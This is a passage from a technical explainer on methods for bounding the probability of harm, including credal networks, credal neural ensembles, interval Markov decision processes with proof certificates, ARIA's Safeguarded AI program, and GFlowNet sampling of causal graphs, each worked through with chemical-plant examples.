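Other methods give up the error guarantee to run faster. *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making* (Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm that fixes the tables of every variable except one. It finds the best choice for the remaining variable by solving a linear program, which computers can do quickly, then moves to another variable and repeats.

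Every step of the search evaluates a member of the credal set, so the result can't exceed the upper probability but can fall below it. In the earlier network, harm occurs when two independent parents agree. Suppose each parent is 0 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. If the search starts with both probabilities at 0.6, the probability of agreement is 0.52. Changing either one to 0.3 lowers it to 0.46, so the search stops, even though changing both to 0.3 would raise it to 0.58.

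Cabañas and Antonucci (2021), in *CREPO*, measured such errors on 378 networks with at most ten variables, all small enough to solve exactly. They also tested their own method, which eliminates variables one at a time but limits each list to *k* points. Whenever a list is too long, the program replaces its two closest points with their midpoint. The midpoint lies inside the original set, so this is also an inner approximation.

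| Method | Typical error (root mean square) | Speed relative to exact elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 0.0058 | 32 times as fast |
| At most 10 points | 0.0011 | 87 times as fast |
| At most 5 points | 0.0045 | 147 times as fast |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point would hardly matter to most guardrails, but that figure is an average over small networks. Neither method reports how far below the maximum it has stopped. On a network too large to solve exactly, a user would need a separate outer bound to tell a good result from a bad one.

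### Bounds from larger sets

A/R+, an algorithm by da Rocha and Cozman, computes outer bounds on polytrees. It extends the interval messages of 2U to variables with more than two values. For these variables, intervals lose detail and enlarge the credal set, so the computed bounds may be too wide but never too narrow. A/R+ still takes exponential time in the worst case.

In *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025) looked for faster outer bounds on chains, where each variable has an arrow only to the next. They use a mass function, which distributes a total of 1 over sets of values instead of single values. Mass on the set {worn, cracked}, for example, is probability that could belong to either condition. The lower probability of an event is the total mass of the sets contained in it, and the upper probability is the total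 mass of the sets that overlap it.

To move one step along the chain, the method takes each set of values of the current variable and multiplies the set's mass by the lower probabilities of the next variable's value given each value in the set. The sum of these products over all sets is the lower probability of the next variable's value. This calculation is not always cautious enough, even though a product of probabilities is never larger than the smallest of them. One of the paper's examples shows this for the event that the plant stays safe. The current variable has four values, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and the lower probabilities of safety given these values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The exact lower probability of safety is 0.52, so the upper probability of harm is 0.48.

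One mass function that reproduces all four intervals puts 0.2 on each value, 0.1 on the set of the two dangerous values and 0.1 on the set of the two safer ones. It gives a lower probability of safety of 0.54 and therefore a harm bound of 46%. This bound is too low because the mass function keeps the last 0.1 on the two safer values, while the credal set allows a distribution that moves it to the dangerous ones.

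Sangalli and colleagues avoid the problem by using a mass function that assigns each value's lower probability to that value and the remaining mass only to sets that leave out at most one value. With three or more values, every such set contains at least one of the two most dangerous ones. They prove that this always gives an outer bound, however long the chain. Some intervals, including those in the example, need widening first, which doesn't affect the guarantee. The best widening gives a harm bound of 49.7% in the example.

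For a chain of *k* variables with *n* values each, the calculation takes on the order of *kn*³ operations. Exact bounds on chains are also tractable, so Sangalli and colleagues could measure how much wider the approximate intervals were. After one step, they were on average 19% wider than the exact ones for two-valued variables, 49% wider for five values and 60% wider for eight. Using a linear program to choose the mass function reduced the excess for eight values to 32%. The excess grows along a chain, and with five-valued variables the simpler method's intervals became about twice as wide as the exact ones. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the bounds are often too wide to be practical, except in cases such as two-valued chains. It is still unknown whether the approach would do better on more complex graphs, where exact bounds are intractable.

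### Messages around a loop

Loopy 2U applies the messages of 2U to graphs with loops. It repeats them until the intervals settle, which usually takes only a few rounds. Evidence can travel around a loop, and the algorithm then counts it again as if it were new. The resulting interval can be too wide, too narrow or in the wrong place, so the method is neither an inner nor an outer approximation. Nobody has proved that the intervals always settle, although they did in every reported test.

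*Generalized Loopy 2U*, by Antonucci, Zaffalon and colleagues, extends the method to variables with more than two values by replacing each one with several binary variables. A simple way is to compute an interval for each new variable, which enlarges the credal set and so gives an outer approximation. A more elaborate way adds variables that select a corner of each original credal set, which preserves the set exactly. In both cases the algorithm then passes messages around loops, so even the outer approximation is no longer guaranteed to contain the exact bounds.

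The elaborate version was more accurate than the simple one in all 13 groups of test networks, and more accurate than a local search in seven. Each round takes time roughly proportional to network size, so it can handle networks too large for the local search. But the mean square error was 0.024 on one version of Alarm, a standard test network. This corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points, which is too large for a harm bound, especially when its direction is unknown.

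### Credal sets of neural posteriors

Credal sets can also come from neural networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023), the user chooses *K* priors over the weights and *S* likelihoods, which can be different network architectures. Variational inference approximates a posterior for every combination, so the method trains *K* × *S* networks. The paper suggests two to five of each are usually enough, or 4 to 25 networks in total. For a new input, each network produces a predictive distribution, and the credal set contains these distributions and all their mixtures.

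The mixtures need no further training because the upper probability always occurs at a corner of the set. Caprio and colleagues state this as a theorem, and *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) also uses it. The upper probability of harm is therefore the largest of the *K* × *S* predictions. Bayes' rule also turns a mixture of priors into a mixture of their posteriors, so with exact inference, *K* posteriors cover infinitely many priors. This is why the two extreme priors in the earlier valve example were enough to find both ends of the posterior range.

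The shortcut doesn't work for entropy, a common measure of uncertainty. If two networks give opposite answers with probability 1, each prediction has zero entropy, but an equal mixture of the two has the maximum, so finding the highest entropy in the set requires an optimization. According to *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), each evaluation takes on the order of *M* × *C* operations for *M* networks and *C* classes, which is a tiny amount of computation compared with training.

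In their image experiments, Caprio and colleagues trained four 20-layer networks for 200 passes through the data. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Each prediction used 20 random draws of the weights from each network, or 80 forward passes in total. Four seeds are a weaker basis for a credal set than four priors that engineers have chosen to cover the range of their disagreement.

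They also predicted the paths of simulated race cars, and compared their method with an ensemble that averages its networks' predictions. The aim was a region that contains the car's whole future path with a stated probability:

| Target | Credal method | Averaged ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.4% | 63.8% |
| 95% | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| 99% | 97.9% | 93.7% |

The credal method did much better, partly because its region is the union of the networks' separate regions and so is wider. Even so, it failed about twice as often as the 99% target allows. In a simulated artificial pancreas, the method reduced the time blood glucose spent at unsafe levels by 2.3% to 5.2% relative to the averaged ensemble when the networks differed in seeds. When they differed in architecture, the results ranged from a 4.4% reduction to a 3.8% increase.

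The theorem about mixtures holds for any finite set of distributions, but the trained networks only approximate the posteriors that the guarantee needs. Suppose a very crude variational family for the original two-theory valve problem contains only "certainly sound" and "certainly worn". If the prior probability of a worn valve is between 5% and 10%, the exact posterior after the alarm is between 24% and 40%, and the upper probability of a leak is 8.6%. Minimizing the reverse divergence selects "certainly sound" for both extreme priors, so the credal set collapses to a single distribution and the reported upper probability is 1%. If the prior instead ranges from 5% to 30%, the fit at the upper end is "certainly worn", and the reported upper probability is 20%, above the exact 14.7%.

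Variational error can therefore move the bound in either direction, and training more networks of the same kind doesn't fix this. Caprio and colleagues consider a collapse highly unlikely in practice and recommend a different family or divergence if it happens. Their conditions ensure that the approximations converge as the data grows without limit, but don't bound the error for a finite dataset. The user also has to assume that the credal sets contain the true prior and likelihood, which Caprio and colleagues acknowledge is either a strong assumption or very hard to verify.

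### Cheaper set-valued networks

More recent methods avoid training many Bayesian networks. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) cites the large amount of computation that variational posteriors require as a reason to replace them. One of its classifiers uses a small ensemble that ordinary training can produce, and another needs only a single model. The guarantee for the credal version still assumes that the true process lies in the set spanned by the ensemble.

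Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, construct a credal set from one trained classifier. They count a model as plausible if the probability it gives to the training data is at least a fraction *α* of the best model's. Their method adds a constant to the classifier's raw score for one class, on every input, and raises or lowers that constant until the adjusted model is barely plausible. The lowest and highest constants give the lower and upper probabilities of that class for any input. Suppose a classifier assigns a 10% probability of harm to each of 100 training cases, 10 of which were harmful. With *α* = 0.15, the probability of harm ranges from about 5% to 17%.

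The method requires no training beyond the original classifier, while the ensembles that Hofman and colleagues compared it with needed around ten networks. It therefore works on large pretrained models that few users have the resources to retrain. Hofman and colleagues measured coverage, the share of inputs for which the true distribution of labels lies in the credal set, on data labeled by many people. By changing *α*, they could reach almost any level of coverage, though higher coverage required larger sets. The ensembles were slightly better at recognizing images from unfamiliar datasets.

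The method has two weaknesses when used to bound harm. Adding a constant to one score covers only a small part of the plausible models, so the upper probability is an inner approximation. The range also depends on the total amount of training data, whether or not the data resemble the case at hand. With 10,000 cases instead of 100, the range in the example shrinks to between 9.4% and 10.6%. It would be just as narrow for a new action unlike any of those cases if the classifier also assigned it 10%.

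*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) addresses the dependence on total data by weighting each training case by its similarity to the new input, measured inside a trained network, and counting only this weighted evidence. If the local estimate of harm is 10% and the weighted evidence amounts to 100 cases, *α* = 0.15 again gives an upper probability of about 17%. If it amounts to only two cases, the upper probability rises to about 75%. Each query takes only one forward pass plus the comparison with the training cases. However, the statistical theory that motivates the choice of *α* holds only in the limit of large samples, and few similar cases exist for the actions for which a guardrail matters most.

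A program may also simplify the set after the network has produced it. In a four-class problem, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) keeps 8 of 24 corners because the number of corners grows too quickly with the number of classes. Removing corners can only shrink the set, so this too is an inner approximation. The upper probability of an event stays exact, however, if at least one of the corners where that event is most probable remains.

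Another option is to train a network to predict the bound itself. *Learning to Bound* (2026) does this for a different problem, the search for the most probable explanation of some evidence. A slow conventional algorithm first computes valid upper bounds for many queries, and a network trained on these bounds can then predict them within milliseconds. The raw predictions can be too low, so a calibration step corrects them to give valid upper bounds with a statistical guarantee. Such guarantees generally apply to queries that resemble the ones used for calibration.

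## Markov decision processes with interval probabilities

For one widely used class of credal models, computers can find exact upper probabilities in seconds or minutes, even with tens of thousands of states. These models are a variant of the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a system that changes step by step while an operator chooses actions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Most applications also attach rewards to the steps, but a harm bound only requires marking some states as harmful and calculating how likely the system is to reach one of them.

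In an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact value. For each state and action, the distributions that satisfy these bounds form a credal set.

### Robust value iteration

Suppose the chemical plant runs a valve for another week. The probability that it leaks is between 0.01 and 0.05, that it needs repair between 0.10 and 0.30, and that it stays safe between 0.60 and 0.90. A leak is the harm, so the probability of harm after a leak is 1. The probability of later harm is 0.2 if the valve needs repair and 0 if it stays safe. The upper probability of harm is the largest weighted average of 1, 0.2 and 0, where the weights are probabilities that lie within the three intervals and sum to 1.

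A solver can find this average by sorting. It ranks the next states from most to least dangerous and assigns each one its lower limit, which uses 0.71 of the probability. It then distributes the remaining 0.29 in the same order, raising each state's probability to its upper limit before moving to the next.

| Next state | Interval | Later harm | Lower limit | Added | Final probability | Contribution to harm |
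|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.01–0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Needs repair | 0.10–0.30 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Safe | 0.60–0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.11 |

The upper probability of harm is 0.11. Raising it would require shifting probability from a less dangerous state to a more dangerous one, which the limits don't allow. Assigning the 0.29 in the opposite order gives the lower probability, 0.03. The solver doesn't have to list the corners of the credal set, and with *n* possible next states, the amount of computation grows only as *n* log *n*.

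The later probabilities, such as the 0.2, come from the same calculation applied further ahead. This method is called robust value iteration, and Iyengar and, in a separate paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui set it out in 2005. It starts with a value of 1 for every harmful state and 0 for every other state. In each round, it updates all the states that are not harmful:

*V*ₖ(*s*) = min over actions *a* of max over distributions *p* of Σ *p*(*s*′) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

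The maximum is over the credal set for state *s* and action *a*, and the sum is over the possible next states *s*′. After *k* rounds, *V*ₖ(*s*) is the upper probability of harm within *k* steps if the operator follows the policy that minimizes it. A guardrail that checks a single action can therefore use this value only if the later actions follow that policy. If another AI system will choose the later actions in an unknown way, the minimum over those actions must become a maximum.

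Applications with rewards usually include a discount factor *γ*, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that, with discounting, each round multiplies the error by at most *γ*. With *γ* = 0.95, an initial error of 1 falls below 0.001 within 135 rounds. However, a discounted total is not a harm bound, because discounting also makes later harm count for less.

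### Rectangularity

The calculation finds the worst distribution for each state and action separately. This is correct only if the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that the distribution for one state and action can be any member of its credal set, whatever the distributions elsewhere. Separate intervals satisfy this condition. Grand-Clément also covers a weaker condition, under which the distributions for different states are independent but those for actions within one state can be linked. Robust value iteration still works in that case if the sets are convex, though the best policy may have to be randomized.

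Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard even for convex sets, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, that it is NP-hard even when the policy is fixed. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a route along the arrows of a graph can visit every point once and return to the start. Each point becomes a state, and transitions can only follow the arrows. The probabilities into each state, like those out of it, must add up to one, which links the states together. The system earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting point, so the worst case is the one that keeps it away longest. In a graph with *n* points, the average time to return is at most *n* steps. The worst-case total reward is 1/(1 − *γ*ⁿ) if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle and higher if it doesn't, so a fast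 way to compute it would also solve an NP-complete problem quickly.

Engineers can avoid this difficulty by ignoring the links. This gives an outer approximation, because the rectangular set contains every combination that the linked set allows. Suppose a leak requires a valve to stick and then a seal to fail. Cold makes the valve more likely to stick and heat makes the seal more likely to fail, so that the valve sticks with probability *p* and the seal then fails with probability 1 − *p*. The temperature is unknown, and *p* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The true upper probability of a leak is the maximum of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25, at *p* = 0.5. A rectangular model allows both failures to have probability 0.8, which gives an upper bound of 0.64. This bound is valid but more than twice the true value. Checking only the endpoints of the range for *p* would give 0.16, which is too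 low, because the maximum of a linked problem need not lie at a corner.

Links between actions can matter even more. Suppose one of two pumps always fails and the other always works, but nobody knows which is which. An operator who picks one at random and switches if it fails has a 50% chance of seeing one failure and will never see a second. Separate intervals for each pump's probability of failure would run from 0 to 1 and allow both pumps to be faulty, so the upper probability of failure would be 1 at every step, whatever the operator did. The rectangular model cannot represent what the first trial reveals about the other pump.

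### Running times and the stopping rule

Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, timed three tools computing the probability of reaching a target within 200 steps in 35 models from the literature. The largest model had 42,634 states, three actions and about 48 million transitions. For this model, on a desktop computer, bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds and PRISM, a general tool for checking probabilistic models, took 1,235 seconds. Their own software, IntervalMDP.jl, took 372 seconds on the CPU and 30 seconds on a graphics card that was several years old. IntervalMDP.jl needed 4.88 GB of memory, somewhat less than the other two.

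The number of transitions affects the running time more directly than the number of states. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports that its prototype can solve models with a million states in under a minute, which is feasible when each state has few possible successors. The prototype also handles credal sets that aren't intervals, such as all distributions within a given distance of an estimate.

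These times are for well-defined calculations on a known model, but the result can still be too low. When value iteration is used to calculate the probability that harm ever occurs, with no limit on the number of steps, it approaches the answer from below and usually never reaches it. Many tools stop when a round changes every value by less than some tolerance. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that this rule is unsound, because the values can still be far from the answer, and that both PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl used it for interval models. Suppose the upper probability of a leak is one in two million per hour, and nothing else about the plant changes. With a tolerance of one in a million, the solver stops after the first round and reports an upper probability of 0.0000005 that a leak eventually happens, when the correct value is 1.

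A fixed time limit avoids the problem, because the solver then runs exactly one round per step. Another solution is to compute a second sequence of values that starts at 1 and moves down. Every value in this sequence is a valid harm bound, so the solver can stop at any time, and the gap between the two sequences shows how much further the bound could fall. The upper sequence can get stuck, though. If the plant can shut down for good, each round copies the shutdown state's initial value of 1, although harm is impossible there. Meggendorfer and colleagues solve this by merging groups of states in which the system could circulate forever, which works if the set of possible next states is known and only their probabilities are uncertain. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) first finds the states from which the requirement is certain to hold or certain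 to fail, and fixes their values at 1 and 0.

Rephrasing the question can also reverse the direction of the error. If harm means failing to reach a safe final state, a solver can compute the lower probability of reaching that state and subtract it from 1. Stopping the iteration early then underestimates the probability of reaching safety, so the harm bound is too high rather than too low.

### The number of variables

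Temperature, pressure and position are continuous, so engineers divide each variable's range into cells and treat every combination of cells as a state. With *κ* cells for each of *n* variables, there are *κ*ⁿ states. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, calculate that an ordinary interval MDP then has to store 2*κ*²ⁿ numbers per action, because any state might lead to any other. If random disturbances affect each variable independently, a factored model can store separate intervals for each variable's next value, which takes only 2*nκ*ⁿ⁺¹ numbers. With ten cells per variable, the totals per action are:

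| Variables | States | Ordinary model | Factored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 200 million | 800,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 2 trillion | 120 million |

The factored model grows more slowly, but a solver still has to compute a value for every state, and ten variables would give ten billion states. In Nazeri and colleagues' tests on five systems with up to four variables, the factored model used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval model.

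Factoring can also tighten the bound. Suppose two independent variables are each 0 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and harm occurs when they agree. The upper probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. An ordinary interval model multiplies the limits, so each of the four joint outcomes has a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. Both kinds of disagreement can then have a probability of 0.16 at once, which gives an upper probability of harm of 0.68. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) explains that multiplying the limits adds joint distributions that no pair of independent variables could produce. In experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, factored models raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. If a common cause affects both variables, however, the factored bound can be too low, as can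 a bound that assumes strong independence in a credal network.

Sorting once is no longer enough to find the exact maximum in a factored model, because the probabilities for different variables multiply. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) compares an exact method, which tries every combination of corners, with two relaxations that search a larger set. The simpler relaxation uses interval arithmetic and is generally fast, but it gives looser bounds.

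Nazeri and colleagues learn the intervals from recorded transitions. Each recording shows where the system went from one point in a cell, but the interval has to hold for every point in that cell. They therefore assume a known limit on how quickly the next state can vary with the current one, and use it to widen each observed outcome into a range. The number of ranges that touch a target cell gives an upper limit on the probability of moving there, and the number that lie entirely inside it gives a lower limit, each with a statistical margin. Suppose a model has five actions and two variables, each divided into ten cells, and none of 1,000 ranges for some state and action touches a harmful cell. If all 20,000 limits in the model are to hold together with 95% confidence, the upper limit for that cell is still about 1.3%. The final bound on harm then also holds with 95% confidence. Collecting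 1,000 recordings for every state and action would take 500,000 recordings in total.

A valid interval model may also be uninformative. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) proves that for some systems, an interval model built on a uniform grid gives a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on the probability of success. A guardrail using such a model would block everything. The bounds can be this loose because the states reachable from one cell overlap several others, and the intervals allow the worst combination of these overlaps at every step.

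### Proof certificates and Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million program of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. It began in 2024 to put ideas like guaranteed-safe AI into practice. The current program thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), calls for a common mathematical language for world models that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Uncertainty is Knightian when nobody can assign it a single probability, and credal sets are one way to represent it. The thesis also lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way to widen what engineers can verify. One of its examples of a safety specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The language is meant to cover far more than interval MDPs, including systems with infinitely many states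 and with neural networks as components.

The thesis relies on proof certificates to keep verification affordable. A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a system meets its specification and that a computer can check much more cheaply than it can find. For an interval MDP with a fixed policy, the certificate can be a list with one number per state, each of which is supposed to be at least the upper probability of harm from that state. The list is valid if it meets two conditions:

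1. No number is negative, and every harmful state has a number of at least 1.
2. The number for every other state is at least as large as the worst-case average of the numbers for its possible next states.

Checking the second condition takes one sorting step per state. In the valve example, where the next states have the numbers 1, 0.2 and 0, a claimed bound of 0.11 passes and one of 0.10 fails. The check doesn't depend on where the numbers came from, so a neural network could propose them. A bad proposal would either fail the check or give a bound that is higher than necessary, but not one that is too low for the model. Meggendorfer and colleagues' solver similarly guesses upper values and then verifies them, because this is faster in practice than working down from 1.

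Certificates help less with some of the harder problems in credal inference. In a credal network of small treewidth, one combination of corners is enough to prove that the upper probability of harm exceeds 5%, but a guardrail needs a proof that no combination gives a probability above 5%, and most computer scientists doubt that a short proof always exists. When the state space is continuous, the second condition has to hold at infinitely many points, so checking it can take a lot of computation. A certificate also proves only that the bound holds in the model. Ammann accepts that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and proposes tools to help people audit them and monitors that compare the model with incoming observations.

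In November 2025 the program canceled a plan to fund specialized machine learning research and moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools. David Dalrymple, the program's director at the time, explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the required abilities anyway. Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director, and he is now a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the program has also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The program is due to end in late 2027.

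Proofs about software usually concern statements that are either true or false, such as whether code can ever read memory it shouldn't. The new projects may show how well AI can find certificates, but they will probably provide less evidence about how much computation it takes to bound harm with sets of probabilities. Energy grids and supply chains, which the program still lists as possible applications, would test this more directly.

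### Planning in infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, uses credal sets in its hypotheses. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes its version of an MDP, the supra-MDP, in which each state and action has a credal set of distributions over the next state. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If probability intervals define the credal sets, this is the interval MDP problem, and planning a fixed number of steps ahead takes one sort per state and action for each step. If linear inequalities define the sets, a linear program replaces the sort, and each step still takes polynomial time.

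The same source includes an algorithm for problems with a finite number of steps and shows that, with discounting, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. It also covers regret bounds, which limit how much an agent loses while it learns which supra-MDP it is in. These bounds don't limit computing time, so an agent could learn from few observations and still need an impractical amount of computation to choose each action.

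Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can depend on the whole history of actions and observations. With ten possible action-observation pairs per step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, too many to treat each as a state. A supra-MDP can reduce the number of states by merging similar ones and enlarging the credal sets to cover their differences. The worst-case guarantee still holds for the original process, but the larger credal sets make it weaker.

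## GFlowNets that sample causal graphs from a posterior

In a causal graph, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. In the chemical plant, an arrow from pump speed to pressure means that raising the speed changes the pressure. An arrow from pressure to speed means that the pump's controller reacts to pressure, so raising the speed by hand doesn't change the pressure. Speed and pressure vary together under both graphs, which may fit records of normal operation equally well. Deleu (2024) warns in *Generative Flow Networks* that choosing arbitrarily between such graphs can lead to unsafe decisions. Deleu instead approximates the posterior over all possible graphs, which is called Bayesian structure learning.

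Two variables allow three causal graphs, three allow 25, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Computing the exact posterior requires the sum of the scores of all graphs. A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would take about 130 years to go through them all for ten variables, and about a million years for eleven. Faster exact methods exist for special cases, but Bayesian inference is hard in the worst case.

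Scoring a single graph takes little compute, because the score is the graph's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that graph. MCMC relies on this, but Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, point out that its random walk can take exponentially long to move between distant groups of high-scoring graphs. A GFlowNet is a network trained on the same scores to build each graph from scratch, so each draw is independent of the one before.

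### Building a graph one arrow at a time

The program starts with the variables and no arrows. At each step, a neural network called the forward policy assigns a probability to stopping and to each arrow that could be added without closing a loop. The program draws an action from these probabilities and repeats until it draws "stop". Each partial graph is a state, and the whole sequence is a trajectory. With ten variables, a trajectory adds at most 45 arrows and each step has at most 91 options, so the network never has to assign probabilities to all 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs at once.

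The score of a finished graph is its reward. Suppose the plant's engineers consider only pump speed and pressure:

| Graph | Prior | Probability of the data | Reward | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Speed → pressure | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Pressure → speed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The rewards add up to 0.40, and dividing by this total gives the posterior. With ten variables nobody knows the total, so training has to work without it. A common training objective, trajectory balance, assigns this loss to each trajectory *τ* that ends in a graph *x*:

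*L*(*τ*) = ( log [ *Z* · *F*(*τ*) / ( *R*(*x*) · *B*(*τ* | *x*) ) ] )²

*F*(*τ*) is the probability that the forward policy produces the trajectory, and *R*(*x*) is the reward. The program learns the number *Z*, an estimate of the total reward, along with the network. *B*(*τ* | *x*) comes from the backward policy, which divides a graph's reward among the orders in which the program could have added its arrows. A graph with three arrows has six such orders, and a simple backward policy gives each 1/6.

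In the plant example, each graph has only one trajectory, so *B* is 1 and the loss is zero when *Z* · *F* equals the reward. Suppose the network starts by giving each graph a probability of 1/3, with *Z* at 0.3. Then *Z* · *F* is 0.10 for every graph, which is too high for the graph with no arrow and too low for the other two. Gradient descent adjusts the network and *Z* to shrink these gaps. If all three losses reach zero, *Z* · *F* equals 0.04, 0.24 and 0.12. The three values of *F* are probabilities that add up to 1, so *Z* must be 0.40. *F* is then 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, which is the exact posterior.

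The argument is the same for any number of variables. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, summing *Z* · *F*(*τ*) over all the orders that lead to one graph gives that graph's reward, because the backward probabilities add up to 1. The sampler then produces each graph with probability proportional to its reward.

### Choosing the trajectories to train on

Ten variables allow more than 10⁶² trajectories, too many to compute the loss on each, so training uses batches. The program repeatedly draws a batch of trajectories, computes their rewards and losses, and updates the network. The simplest method, on-policy training, draws trajectories from the current forward policy. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference*, proved that on-policy training with trajectory balance moves the forward policy, on average, in the same direction as minimizing the reverse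 KL divergence. This training therefore carries the same risk of fitting one peak of the posterior and missing the others.

Off-policy training uses trajectories from a source other than the current forward policy. A common method follows the forward policy most of the time but chooses a random action with a small probability *ε*. Other methods replay trajectories from earlier in training, or start from a known good graph and remove its arrows one at a time. In principle, any source works if every trajectory has some chance of appearing. Trajectory balance can use these trajectories without reweighting them, whereas ordinary variational methods have to reweight outside samples, which can make the updates very noisy. Whitammer and colleagues found that off-policy training helped most when the target distribution had many separate peaks, and Deleu also reports an advantage for it on causal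 graphs.

Researchers dispute how much of that advantage is due to trajectory balance. Da Silva, da Silva and Mesquita (2024), in *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets*, suggest that the variational methods in the 2022 comparison may have done badly because their gradient estimates were biased and noisy. After reducing the noise, they found that minimizing a divergence directly often trained a GFlowNet faster than the usual losses. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found that GFlowNets were sensitive to off-policy training, which surprised them given the earlier results.

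The form of the loss also affects training. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) generalizes trajectory balance to other divergences. In one test, on a grid with four high-reward regions, GFlowNets trained with losses based on the forward KL divergence or the Hellinger distance found all four regions and fitted the distribution faster than with standard trajectory balance. With a loss based on the Pearson divergence, the GFlowNet stayed in the first region it found.

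### How a low loss can hide a missing graph

Suppose that raising the pump speed has a 20% chance of causing a leak if speed affects pressure, and a 1% chance otherwise. The exact posterior predictive probability of a leak is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.01, or 12.4%. Now suppose that training has gone wrong, so that the network gives "speed → pressure" a probability of one in a million, "no arrow" 25% and "pressure → speed" 75%, and *Z* has settled at 0.16.

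For the two common graphs, *Z* · *F* is 0.04 and 0.12, which matches their rewards, so their losses are almost zero. The loss on the missing graph is about 202, but on-policy training draws it only once in a million trajectories, so it adds 0.0002 to the average loss. The engineers would see an almost perfect training curve, but the sampler would give a 1% chance of a leak, and its total variation distance from the true posterior would be 0.60.

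The learned value of *Z* doesn't reveal the problem either. Deleu shows that the true total is exactly *Z* multiplied by the average of *R* · *B*/(*Z* · *F*) over trajectories from the forward policy. In this example, the ratio is 1 for nearly every draw and 1.5 million for the missing graph. The true average is 2.5, which would correct *Z* from 0.16 to 0.40, but an estimate from a few thousand draws would almost certainly be 1.

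Random exploration easily solves the problem when there are only two variables. If 5% of actions are random, about one trajectory in 60 ends in the missing graph. With ten variables, fewer than one in a hundred billion completely random trajectories would end in a particular graph with ten arrows. Training on some graphs also changes the network's probabilities for similar ones, which can guide the search, but this helps less if the missing graphs look very different from those the network has already found.

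Mode dropping also appears on standard benchmarks. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, 2026) tested several training methods on four-dimensional grids, estimating each sampler's error from 100,000 draws. The exact target distribution on these grids is known, and high rewards lie in 16 equally weighted corner regions. The table converts their results to total variation distance. It also gives the distance that a perfect sampler would show from random noise alone, which is calculated from the grid's rewards.

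| Training method | 65,536 cells | 1,048,576 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Detailed balance (enforces balance at each step) | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Subtrajectory balance (enforces it on partial trajectories) | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Stable GFlowNets | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Perfect sampler | about 0.10 | about 0.31 |

On the larger grid, the unrounded distance for trajectory balance is 0.9375, or 15/16, in all five runs. A sampler that covered one corner region and missed the other fifteen would get the same score. Most of the other methods scored close to a perfect sampler. Lei and colleagues' own method, Stable GFlowNets, limits sudden jumps in the loss. On these grids, it also used draws from the exact target distribution, which wouldn't be available for a real posterior.

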